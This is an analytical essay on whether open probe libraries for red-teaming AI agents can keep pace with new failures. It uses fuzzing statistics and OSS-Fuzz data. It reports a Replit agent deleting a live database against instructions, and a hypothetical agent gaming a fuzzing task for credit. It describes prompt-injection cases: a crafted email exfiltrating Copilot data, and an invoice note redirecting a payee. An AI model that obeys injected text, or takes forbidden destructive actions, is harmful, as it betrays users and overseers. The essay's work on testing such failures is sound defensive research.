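# Can open, crowdsourced probe libraries keep pace with new failures of AI agents?

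## What a probe library contains, and what keeping pace would mean

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code shell. A probe is a stored test that tries to make an agent misbehave in one particular way. A probe library is a shared, versioned collection of probes, with the code to run and score them. The best-known libraries are open source, so anybody can read the probes and submit new ones.

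Agents change quickly, and so do the ways they fail. Volunteers and outside contributors may not be able to add, check and update probes fast enough to keep up. Whether they can depends partly on what a probe consists of, since that determines how much work a new one takes, and partly on what counts as keeping up.

### How an agent's failure differs from a bad answer

An AI agent can do harm directly, for example by sending an email, issuing a refund or deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person believes it or acts on it. The harm an agent does this way lies in the action and in the records it changed. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, accordingly separates failures of behaviour, such as unsafe tool use, from cases where the text itself is the harm. Below, a failure mode means any recurring way in which an agent does harm or breaks its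 rules.

Anyone who reads only the agent's replies can easily miss such a failure. In *GreyZone*, a benchmark for tools that attack agents, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the consequences may show up in tool calls or stored data and not in the final response. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because an agent may say it has leaked a secret when nothing has reached anybody.

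Some failures require an attacker, who often uses indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that an agent reads during a task to divert it from its user's wishes. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Agents can also fail without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues both cases among 487 publicly reported events. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts the accidental failures by where they start. The agent may misread its goal, or its operator may have given it far too broad a mandate ("resolve all complaints")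 or an endless retry loop.

Kumar and colleagues count 92 records of accidents, meaning failures with no attacker, but that figure includes physical machines. Among generative AI systems that took the action themselves, their tables give 38 accidents out of 336 records, or 11%. Those 38 include 34 of the 81 records in which somebody suffered real harm. These shares don't measure how often accidents happen or cause harm, because an accident mostly becomes public when it hurts someone, while security researchers publish plenty of attacks that have hurt nobody. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Still, the counts suggest that a library made up only of attacks would leave out failures behind a good part of the documented damage. Testing for accidents takes a different kind of probe, one that gives the agent an ordinary task under awkward conditions,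 such as excessive permissions or a half-finished earlier job.

### One probe, from stored prompt to score

garak, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, divides the work into clearly named parts. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines them:

- The generator is the connection to the system under test. It takes a prompt and returns the output.
- The probe holds the prompts, or the rules for building them, and controls how often to send them.
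- A buff alters prompts on their way out, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them.
- The detector examines the output for signs of a single failure mode.
- The evaluator turns the detector's judgments into pass and fail counts.
- The harness runs the whole sequence.

Engineers elsewhere often use "harness" to mean all the code that connects a test to the system under test, and this broader sense is the useful one for agents.

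For example, someone might add a note to a test company's invoice, asking the assistant to change the payee to a made-up name, "Test Payee 7". In garak's template for text planted in documents, the stored probe would consist of a task (fill in the payment form from this invoice), the invoice with a marker where the note belongs, the note, and a trigger, which is a string that counts as a failure if it appears in the output.

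When a user starts the run, garak's harness by default loads the probe and looks up which detectors go with it. The probe inserts the note into the invoice, and a buff may reword the result. The generator then sends the prompt and collects five replies, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Five is the default number, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The detector searches each reply for "Test Payee 7".

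Suppose it finds the name in one reply out of five. The plain attack success rate is then 20%. garak's *Reporting* objects that this understates the danger, since an attacker can keep retrying and needs to succeed only once. So garak adds a figure called hit@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k tries gets through. For n replies of which c show the failure, the standard estimator is

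hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With one failure in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 60% and hit@5 is 100%. The last figure records only that the prompt got through once. It is no forecast: if the true chance is one in five, five fresh tries will produce at least one failure about 67% of the time.

A real result looks much the same. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a result for Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 on a garak probe that plants text in a translation task. Of 256 scored replies, 55 (21.5%) passed.

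All of this depends on the detector, which sometimes makes mistakes. If the assistant wrote "the seventh test account" where the probe expected the exact name, a string search would miss it. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses precision (the share of flagged replies that are real failures) to track false alarms, and recall (the share of real failures that the detector flags) to track misses. It combines them in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Some of garak's detectors don't have an F1 score yet.

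A deeper difficulty with agents is that whether a run counts as a failure depends on which failure mode the probe claims to test. Zhou and colleagues ran into this with almost exactly this example. They tested a banking assistant with an invoice whose note tried to redirect the payment. In one run, the assistant retrieved the invoice, picked the attacker's name as the payee, chose a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm, as its instructions required. The run ended there. A detector searching the reply for the attacker's name would have reported a failure. Zhou and colleagues used an oracle, a detector that decides from records of what the agent did. Theirs required a new outgoing transaction, and no money had moved, so they did not count the run as a failure. Both verdicts are defensible, because the note diverted the agent but the confirmation step held. A contributor therefore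 has to settle which failure mode the probe tests before anyone can score it.

An agent probe therefore needs more than a prompt and a search string. Each test in GreyZone specifies the application, its starting state, the security policy, the violation the attacker wants, the limits on the attacker's access, and the oracle. The testers also restore a clean copy of the application before every attempt, since one attack can change data that the next run depends on. A volunteer has to build all of this, and a maintainer has to keep it working. garak has a probe for agents, switched off by default, that saves some of this work by having a second model study each of the agent's tools and write attacks tailored to it. But the matching detector has a model judge the agent's replies and does not inspect the application's records, so the problem with the invoice would remain.

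### Stored attacks and generated ones

Three other open tools are often mentioned alongside garak, whose catalogue has more than 190 probes. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a toolkit built by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and by outside contributors. It supports automated scans, attacks over several turns of conversation, and testing led by a person. Promptfoo combines plugins, which write hostile inputs for one type of weakness, with strategies, which determine how to deliver them. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, which is now part of OpenAI but still open source. DeepTeam comes from the founders of Confident AI. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* lists more than 50 types of vulnerability and more than 20 attack methods, and a model judges whether the attacks succeed. All four tools are centred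 on a company, so "crowdsourced" here mostly means that outsiders add to a project that a firm's staff started or now run.

The tools differ in where their attacks come from. Giskard, which has its own scanner, says in its documentation, *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners*, that garak mainly replays a fixed set of published attacks regardless of the agent's purpose, while DeepTeam has a model write new attacks on every run from a description of the agent. Replaying stored attacks makes two runs comparable. Generated attacks fit the target better, but the score may change only because the attacks did. The two approaches overlap, as in garak's agent probe. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop in which the tool revises its attack after each failure until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

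A model that writes attacks can easily produce many variations on a known failure, but keeping pace with new failures probably still depends on people, because somebody has to name each failure and define what counts as one. DeepTeam's model writes attacks for the vulnerabilities on its list, and a failure mode missing from the list has no judge. A strong attacking model might trigger a new failure by accident, but without a suitable oracle the tool would probably not detect it.

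### Fuzzing and bug bounties

Two older software security practices with long records partly resemble a probe library. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. The fuzzer alters inputs from a stored set, called a corpus, and adds the altered inputs that reach new parts of the code to that set. Coverage is the share of code lines that the inputs run. In continuous fuzzing, engineers repeat the process as the program changes. A probe library is something like a corpus because people rerun its stored inputs against each new version of a target.

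A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. Somebody must triage every report by reading it, reproducing the problem, and deciding whether it is valid, new and important. Submissions to open probe libraries need the same triage, though contributors are usually unpaid.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to deciding whether a failure has happened. A crash is visible, and the same input will generally crash the same build again. Even crashes can mislead, though. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes a faulty fuzzing program, crashes it, and gets credit for finding a flaw in the target. But agents' results are much harder to reproduce than programs', because chance enters every run. *AgentLens* (2026) put one coding agent through the same 32 test points five times. The agent passed 15 every time, failed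 one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. For the least consistent model, a separate set of repeats on 87 tasks, including those 50, gave 25%, so the estimate of variation is itself unstable. These tests covered ordinary work, not attacks, but there is no reason to expect probes to be free of the same randomness.

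An agent's failure can also be partial, which has no real equivalent among the crashes a fuzzer finds. When Zhou and colleagues tried to extract three protected facts from an office assistant, one tool obtained one fact in its first run, two in its second and all three in its third.

Intermittent failures make submissions slow to triage, because maintainers have to run each one many times. If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent run, they need about ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that happens one time in five takes 14 runs, and one that happens one time in twenty takes 59. A maintainer who runs a submission once or twice without seeing the failure has learned very little about whether the contributor was right.

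### Five measures

"Keeping pace" can mean several things, and a library can do well on one while falling behind on another. Five measures pin it down:

1. The delay from a failure's first appearance to a working public probe. In practice the clock has to start at the first public report, so the true delay is longer. "Working" means that the probe has brought about the failure in a real target and that its detector noticed.
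2. The share of known failures that the library covers, counting failure modes and not probes.
3. The share of submissions that are both valid and new. A submission that shows a flaw already reported is a duplicate, even if its wording differs.
4. The hours of triage that the submissions require, including the repeated runs.
5. The share of probes that have gone stale, meaning that they still run but no longer say anything about how current agents fail.

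The second measure is the easiest to overstate by accident. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases, and found that the cases covered three of the registry's twelve types of agent system or component. Every case involved an attacker. Adding another thousand similar cases would not have increased coverage. The denominator is also a problem, because "known" failures are the ones that somebody chose to publish. A single research site supplies 75 of the registry's 336 records of generative systems that took actions.

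Stale probes are hard to detect because a stale probe and a well-defended agent both produce a clean result. A probe that never ran does too, and Giskard warns that a scan with zero failures may be one in which the probes did not load.

Improving one of these measures can also make another worse. Admitting every probe immediately keeps delays short but lets duplicates and broken tests accumulate, while requiring an oracle and sixty repeat runs makes probes trustworthy but late. A reasonable standard is that a library keeps pace if its coverage of known failures holds steady or rises, new probes arrive while agents in use still show the failures those probes test for, and its maintainers have enough hours to do the triage.

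## What the mathematics of discovery predicts about new finds, duplicates and backlogs

Maintainers can use duplicate submissions to estimate how many failure modes nobody has submitted yet. If nearly every submission shows a failure they have already seen many times, those contributors probably don't have much left to find, but if many failures have turned up only once, there are probably plenty more.

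Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from the insects in their traps. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing. Each input a fuzzer generates is like a trapped insect, and its species is whatever the tester hopes to discover, such as a new path through the code. For a probe library, each valid submission can be treated as an insect and its failure mode as the species.

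### Estimating what is missing

The simplest estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it while breaking Enigma codes. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is new is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of finds so far, duplicates included, and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose a library has received 1,000 valid submissions, and 40 failure modes appear in only one of them. The chance that the next valid submission shows something new is then about 40/1,000, or 4%, and maintainers should expect to read about 25 more before they meet a new failure mode.

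This works because a submission picked at random from the pile has a 40 in 1,000 chance of showing a failure mode that no other submission shows. Such a submission would have counted as new if it had arrived last.

The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide to the chance of another than the Good–Turing estimate. When Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library, the chance implied by the time since the last new path could jump by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds. The Good–Turing estimate was far steadier. It was about 7 in a million after 12 hours (447 paths seen exactly once, divided by 63.6 million inputs) and about 8 in ten million after 24 hours.

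The estimate needs the raw count of encounters, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. Because a deduplicated list records every flaw exactly once, the formula gives 100% however complete the list is. Maintainers who close duplicates without recording them lose the data they would need for the estimate.

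Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also call the estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 50 encounters averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the simulated samples. Anyone who wants a guarantee needs a wider margin, especially if they keep checking the estimate and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough.

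Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived a bound that stays valid under this kind of repeated checking. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, whose failures a model had sorted into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

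A second estimate, Chao2, gives the total number of species that the same methods could reach:

Ŝ = S(n) + Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here S(n) is the number of different failure modes that n submissions have shown so far, Q₁ is the number that exactly one submission showed, Q₂ is the number that exactly two showed, and Ŝ is the estimated total. If Q₂ is zero, Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2 replaces the fraction. Chao2 works whether each submission shows one failure mode or several.

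Suppose the 1,000 submissions cover 120 failure modes, of which 40 appeared once and 20 twice. The estimated total is 120 + 1,600/40 = 160, so the library is still missing a quarter of the reachable failure modes, even though only 4% of new submissions are likely to show one of them. Both figures can be true because the missing modes are rare. The 4% is spread across 40 modes, so each has about a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a given submission. Finding a typical one would take about another 1,000 submissions.

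The Chao2 figure is a lower bound on what the same searchers could find with the same methods. Böhme compares what those methods can't find to species small enough to slip through a net. Even for what they can find, the estimate can stay too low for a long time. In tests of a related estimate, Chao1, on the XML parser libxml2, the figures after 48 hours imply a total of roughly 9,900 paths, but the fuzzer had found more than 10,800 after 800 hours.

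A plateau can also be temporary. In the run on the image library, discoveries seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths just before the sixth hour. The count then rose sharply and eventually passed 5,000. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds an input that reaches an unexplored region of the program. The first attack on an agent through its long-term memory might lead to a similar jump in a library that had contained only attacks through email.

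### Why new flaws grow dearer

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how much more a fuzzer finds when it gets more machines. They used over four CPU-years of data from almost 300 open-source programs and two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. Their claim has two halves, and both concern the same randomised fuzzer:

- Finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines.
- Finding a fixed number of additional flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, so the cost of new flaws grows exponentially.

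In a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in five hours and forty minutes. But assuming, for illustration, that each further vulnerability requires doubling the number of machines, finding ten more would require 1,024 times as many.

The model behind this is short. If an input has probability pᵢ of exposing flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

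S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

and 2ˣ times as many machines simply replace n with 2ˣn. For one flaw with a small pᵢ, doubling the inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding it, just as a second lottery ticket doubles the chance of winning. That is why known flaws are cheap to find again. The flaws that remain unknown, however, are mostly those with a much smaller pᵢ, because the fuzzer has already picked off the easy ones.

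Their simulation shows why a linear increase in finds requires exponentially more machines. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary flaws a chance of 2⁻ˣ of turning up on one machine in the time allowed, with x drawn uniformly between 0 and 32. Some flaws were nearly certain to appear, and others had a chance of one in billions. Each doubling of the number of machines brings the next band of about 31 flaws (1,000/32) within reach. The number of new finds per doubling therefore stays constant, but each doubling requires adding twice as many machines as the last.

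This result depends on how unevenly the chances of finding each flaw are spread. Böhme and Falk say that the law fails if all flaws are equally likely to be found or if only one is left. They simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the time stamps of existing runs. This assumes that machines can share their finds instantly and for free, so real costs would be higher. Most of the data concern code coverage, with far fewer on actual vulnerabilities.

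Nobody has established that agents' failures follow the same distribution, although some are probably easier to trigger than others. If the law roughly holds, a library gains little by asking the same contributors to run the same attack generators for longer. But rerunning old probes on a new agent still takes little effort and quickly shows whether known failures have come back.

### When a different searcher is worth more than extra effort

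The probability pᵢ depends on both the flaw and the searcher. People who write hostile emails might push an agent into an endless retry loop once in 100,000 attempts, while someone who gives the agent a half-finished job and an unreliable server might see the loop once in 50. The email writers would need 2,000 times as many attempts, or about eleven doublings of effort, to find this failure as often.

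Practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk similarly concluded that better input generation and better feedback help more than extra machines. This was informed opinion, not an experimental result, but it follows from the model.

A newcomer adds mostly duplicates if the failures that are rare for everybody else are also rare for the newcomer. For example, a new tool that rewords the same published attacks would add mostly duplicates, even if its code were very different. Researchers ran eight fuzzers on the image program JasPer more than 15,000 times in total, without fixing anything between runs. The runs exposed 77 distinct coding mistakes, with many repeats, according to the blog Shape of Code (2023). Combining tools doesn't guarantee enough variety either. The four tools that Zhou and colleagues tested on agents together covered only 18 of 46 attack scenarios.

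The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough way to tell the two cases apart. If it puts the existing crowd's chance of a new find at 4%, and a newcomer's first 100 valid submissions contain four new failure modes, the newcomer is searching in much the same places as everyone else. Thirty new failure modes would be good evidence that the newcomer's approach is different.

Searchers also need to see each other's results. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk found that 32 fuzzers that kept their discoveries to themselves scaled little better than 32 that learned nothing from their own results. Fuzzers that shared a corpus did far better. This favours open libraries, because a contributor can start from a probe that someone else has already got working.

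### A target that keeps changing

So far this section has assumed that the program under test stays the same. But agents get new models and tools, and each change can introduce new failures, including ones that are easy to find. The discovery curve then restarts. Ordinary software behaves similarly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzers found.

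New finds are easier to make when a new version of an agent brings fresh failures, which can give a misleading impression of progress. If each doubling of effort yields one further find, a group that spends 1,024 hours on a single version makes ten finds beyond those of the first hour. If the same group spends 256 hours on each of four successive versions, all with fresh failures, it makes eight such finds per version, or 32 in total. The total more than triples, but each version is covered less thoroughly. A library's count of new probes is therefore a poor measure of whether it is keeping pace.

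Repairs can also restart the curve. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe a bug as a closed door that keeps anyone from reaching the bugs behind it until it is fixed. For example, an agent that gets stuck at a login page can't misuse the account until a repair lets it log in. An estimate made before the repair applies only to the old version.

### Backlogs and the price of a confirmed flaw

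Someone still has to read what contributors send in. The rule for the backlog is simple arithmetic:

backlog next week = backlog this week + arrivals − triage capacity

Each week, the backlog changes by the number of new submissions minus the number the maintainers can triage, though it can't fall below zero. If 60 submissions arrive each week and the maintainers can triage 45, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. A submission that arrives then waits more than 17 weeks if the maintainers work in order. By that time the agent may have changed, and other contributors may have submitted the same failure because they couldn't see it in the queue.

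Even a small shortfall in maintainers' capacity makes the backlog keep growing, and working through the queue faster for a week or two doesn't fix the problem. Either submissions have to fall or capacity has to rise permanently. Tools that generate attacks make the problem worse if they increase submissions while the number of maintainers stays the same.

The cost rule concerns how much of the reading is wasted:

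reports read per confirmed flaw = 1 / confirmed rate

The confirmed rate is the share of submissions that prove to be real. Maintainers read five reports for each real flaw if the rate is 20%, and twenty if it is 5%. But a real flaw may still be a duplicate. If 20% of submissions are real and 4% of the real ones are new, maintainers read 1/(0.20 × 0.04) = 125 reports for each new failure mode, which takes more than 62 hours at half an hour per report. The team that can triage 45 reports a week would add a new failure mode roughly every three weeks, even if its queue were always full.

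Doubling the confirmed rate helps this team as much as doubling its staff. Doubling the share of real failures that are new helps just as much, and the team could do this by, for instance, recruiting contributors who search differently.

Automatic judges can take over some of the reading, but the project then needs more sessions. In one version of the method from Li and colleagues, an automatic judge labels most sessions and trusted labels correct for its mistakes. The number of trusted labels needed for the 10% guarantee fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose from 3,045 to 8,943. This is a good trade if sessions are easy to run and expert time is scarce, which is probably true of most volunteer projects. It is less good when each session requires resetting a whole application.

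### How well agents fit the assumptions

The backlog and cost rules hold for any kind of submission. The estimates of which failures are still missing rest on further assumptions, and nearly all of these are doubtful for AI agents.

Randomness is the easiest difficulty to deal with. Böhme requires that the same input always belong to the same species, which is false for an agent that fails on the same input one time in five. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each complete run, including any randomness in it, as one sample. The probability of finding a failure is then the chance that somebody tries an input that can trigger it, multiplied by the chance that the agent fails on that input. To use this approach properly, a library would have to log every run, including those without failures.

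Agreeing on what counts as one failure is harder. Böhme notes that even taxonomic experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Ag	failures don't come with a taxonomy, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimates to machine learning, treats choosing the unit as a key step. This choice can easily change the result a great deal. If a strict triager decides that 30 of the 40 failures seen once are variants of common ones, the estimated chance of a new find drops from 4% to 1% without any further testing. One sensible definition, from Li and colleagues, counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. An engineer can at least check this, though two engineers may still disagree.

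Contributors also copy each other, which violates the estimates' assumption that finds are independent. Suppose that 20 of the 40 failures seen once are published and each attracts one copycat submission. That leaves 20 failures seen once and 40 seen twice. The estimated chance of a new find falls to about 2%, and the Chao2 total falls from 160 to 125. The library now appears 96% complete instead of 75%, although the 20 copies revealed no new failures.

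The opposite happens if contributors check the library first and send in only what is missing. Nearly everything then appears once, and the estimated chance of a new find approaches 100%. For much the same reason, Böhme excludes a class of fuzzers that aim to take a new path with every input. An open library probably attracts both kinds of contributor, and the two errors may not cancel.

Finally, the agent may change while submissions are coming in. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the tasks used in testing and those in real use by giving more weight to tasks that the tests underrepresent. But they call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, because past draws then provide no information about future ones. Submissions gathered over a year from several versions of several agents are close to that case.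 The estimates are much more reliable if a fixed group of testers works on one frozen version and records every result. Maintainers could arrange such tests from time to time while still accepting open submissions.

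## What years of continuous fuzzing show about discovery rates

Google's OSS-Fuzz has continuously fuzzed open-source programs since 2016. By September 2025 it covered 1,311 projects, and it has helped developers find and fix more than 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026). No probe library for agents is old enough to have a comparable record, so OSS-Fuzz is probably the best evidence on whether tests keep finding problems year after year.

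### From build to private report

OSS-Fuzz can't test a program until somebody writes a fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's generated bytes to one part of the program. The project's maintainer or an outside volunteer can do this, according to Google's OSS-Fuzz documentation. After Google accepts the project, most of the remaining work is automatic:

1. OSS-Fuzz regularly builds the latest version of the program together with its fuzz targets.
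2. ClusterFuzz, the system that runs the fuzzers on many machines, fetches the build and the stored corpus and generates new inputs, by default for about ten minutes a day.
3. When an input crashes the program, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug is a duplicate, trims the input to a minimal one that still causes the crash, and works out which range of code changes introduced the bug.
4. If the bug is new, ClusterFuzz files a report that only the project's members can see.
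5. Once the developers have fixed the bug, ClusterFuzz runs the input again and closes the report if the crash has gone.

The report normally becomes public within 90 days. A fix brings the date forward, though sources differ on how far. According to Google's documentation, the report becomes public on the day ClusterFuzz verifies the fix, while *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes a further wait of 30 days. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* also allow a 14-day grace period if the developers have already scheduled a patch. Delaying publication gives developers time to distribute a repair before attackers can read the input that causes the crash. Developers met the 90-day deadline for 90% of the bugs they fixed, and the median repair took 5.3 days.

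A fuzz target can keep finding bugs for years without further work from the volunteer who wrote it. ClusterFuzz also reproduces and deduplicates the bugs, which maintainers would otherwise have to do themselves.

### Old bugs first, then a steady trickle

Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, each with at least a year of records. For every session number, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found a bug. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The rate first fell below 5% at the 26th session. It then stayed close to a median of 2.19% for more than 2,000 sessions and declined only slightly. They counted only bugs that developers later fixed, so the rate for all reports would be somewhat higher.

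A rate of 2.19% sounds negligible, but a project with one session a day would still have about eight bug-finding sessions a year.

The early rush consists largely of bugs that existed before fuzzing began. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) traced 8,114 bugs to the code changes that introduced them and found that 47% were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. Bug reports became rarer over time in 94.6% of 562 projects. When the study excluded the older bugs, the share with a downward trend fell to 51.9% of the 536 projects that still had enough data. In nearly half of those projects, fuzzing was finding newer bugs at a steady or rising rate.

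These newer bugs come from changes to the code. *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) examined about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz reports and found that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs. The share rises as a project ages, from 20% for its first report to 92% after a few hundred. Keller and colleagues found a lower overall share in their sample, with 53% of bugs arising after the project joined OSS-Fuzz, but they could trace fewer than a fifth of the reports they collected.

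Zhu and Böhme also describe a typical new project as getting two or three reports a day at first and then a constant three or four a week. That is far more than eight a year, probably because a few very busy projects dominate any count of reports. *Does Programming Language Matter?* covers 61,444 bugs in 559 projects. C++ projects are 47% of the projects but have 77% of the bugs. The median project had about 0.02 bugs per build, while the average across all builds was 0.06.

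All this is compatible with the exponential cost of new finds on a fixed program, because developers keep supplying new versions.

The measured time OSS-Fuzz takes to find a new bug depends a great deal on how a study dates the bug's introduction. Ding and Le Goues report a median of five days from introduction to detection. Keller and colleagues report a median of 324 days, although developers needed only two days to respond once they knew about a bug. Ding and Le Goues dated bugs using the range of changes that ClusterFuzz had identified, whereas Keller and colleagues searched the project's history for the change that wrote the faulty lines. Much of the gap is probably due to mistakes that sit in a program for months before someone writes a fuzz target that reaches them or another change exposes them.

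### Bursts

The average discovery rate is steady across hundreds of projects, but the rate within each project is very uneven. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020. In many of the projects with more than 200 bugs, the fuzzers found little for long stretches and then a great many bugs in short bursts. These bursts resemble the jump in Böhme's run on the image library, and ClusterFuzz makes them sharper by giving more machines to fuzz targets that are currently finding new coverage.

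Bursts of reports are bad for maintainers even if the average load is manageable. Suppose a team can triage 45 reports a week and usually receives 40. If 300 arrive in one week, the team will end the week with a backlog of 255. It can clear only five of those a week on top of its usual load, so the backlog will last 51 weeks. A probe library might face the same problem when somebody publishes a new class of attack and many contributors submit variants of it.

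### What coverage measures, and what it misses

OSS-Fuzz publishes daily reports of each project's line coverage. Shirai and colleagues took the median coverage across projects at each session number and found that it rose almost without interruption, with a rank correlation of 0.962 (1 would mean it never fell). But when they calculated the correlation separately for each project, the median was 0.006. Coverage rose over time in some projects and fell in others, with no typical direction.

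Both figures can be right. A rank correlation measures only direction, so a tiny but steady rise scores as high as a large one. The overall figure also compares different groups of projects, because only long-established projects had reached their 2,000th session, and those may have had better tests.

The encryption library mbedtls shows how coverage can fall even when nothing is wrong with the tests. Over 2,247 coverage reports, its correlation was −0.99. The tests ran almost the same number of lines throughout, but the program kept growing. Tests that run 60,000 lines, for example, cover 75% of an 80,000-line program but only 60% of a 100,000-line one. A probe library's coverage would fall in the same way if its maintainers only kept its existing probes working while agents acquired new tools.

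Shirai and colleagues then compared coverage before and after each session, using 5,465 bug reports that they could match to coverage data for the same version of the program.

| Line coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |

Coverage thus rose or fell in about 79% of the sessions that found bugs and 39% of those that did not. Shirai and colleagues suggest that coverage falls when developers have made large changes to the code, and new code is a good place to look for new bugs. If so, the code changes lead to both the shift in coverage and the discovery of bugs, and the shift does not itself produce the discovery.

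Combining these shares with the 2.19% rate suggests that a session in which coverage changed would have about a 4.4% chance of finding a bug, against 0.7% for a session in which it didn't. Most sessions find nothing either way, but someone with limited machine time should spend more of it after a big change.

Running the changed code isn't enough to find bugs quickly, however. *Does Programming Language Matter?* measures patch coverage, the share of newly changed lines that the tests run. The median was 22.9% for Python projects and below 10% for those in C, C++, Java and Rust. Yet fuzzers took a median of 26.8 days to find Python bugs, compared with 2.8 days for Java and 9.5 for C++. Other differences between the projects may explain this, and the comparison includes only projects with at least ten bugs. Even so, the result is consistent with *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer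 Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022), which warns that the fuzzer with the highest coverage may not be the best at finding bugs.

### How far the record applies to agents

When code changes, fuzz targets written years ago still catch new bugs, and nobody has to think of a new attack. Stored probes should be able to do the same when an agent gets a new model or tool.

But probes may do less well than fuzzing, for two reasons. Fuzzing generates new inputs in every session, while a library of fixed prompts repeats the same ones. Probes that generate attacks are closer to fuzzing. Changes in agents are also harder to trace. ClusterFuzz can narrow a new bug down to a range of code changes, but when a company replaces the model inside an agent, all of the agent's behavior may change at once, with no series of smaller changes to search.

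Randomness will probably make a library of agent probes slower than OSS-Fuzz at finding failures. ClusterFuzz usually ignores crashes that it can't reproduce and reports them only if they are very frequent. Even with this filter, 13% of the bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied were flaky, meaning that the stored input didn't reliably trigger them. The median flaky bug took 34 days to detect, compared with four days for the rest, and developers had left 86% of flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Many agent failures are flaky in this sense, whereas OSS-Fuzz gets its speed largely from bugs that behave the same way every time.

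A fuzzer reports only the failures its oracle can detect, so a steady flow of discoveries doesn't show that it is catching every kind of failure. Keller and colleagues examined 18,794 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in projects that also had published vulnerabilities with a recorded type. Only 9.2% of these bugs matched the type of any vulnerability published for the same project. Similarly, a probe library that can detect leaked secrets but not runaway loops could keep reporting new leaks for years while missing every loop.

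### Coverage when behaviour isn't in the code

Fuzzers use line coverage to detect when an input has done something new, and engineers use it to measure what share of the code they have tested. Agents have no accepted equivalent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes practitioners as relying on project-specific judgments, such as covering edge cases or sampling past runs, which makes it hard to compare one project's testing with another's.

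Agents are difficult to fuzz because most of their behaviour comes from the model and not from the code around it. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that can read a file or overwrite it. The agent runs the same code for both actions, but the consequences are completely different. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the sequence of tools the agent calls, and keep a test for further variation if it leads to a new sequence.

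This feedback guides the search fairly well. In tests with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, switching off the feedback lowered the share of attack goals the tool achieved from 70.7% to 59.6%. On the hard goals, the share fell by half, from 43.3% to 21.6%.

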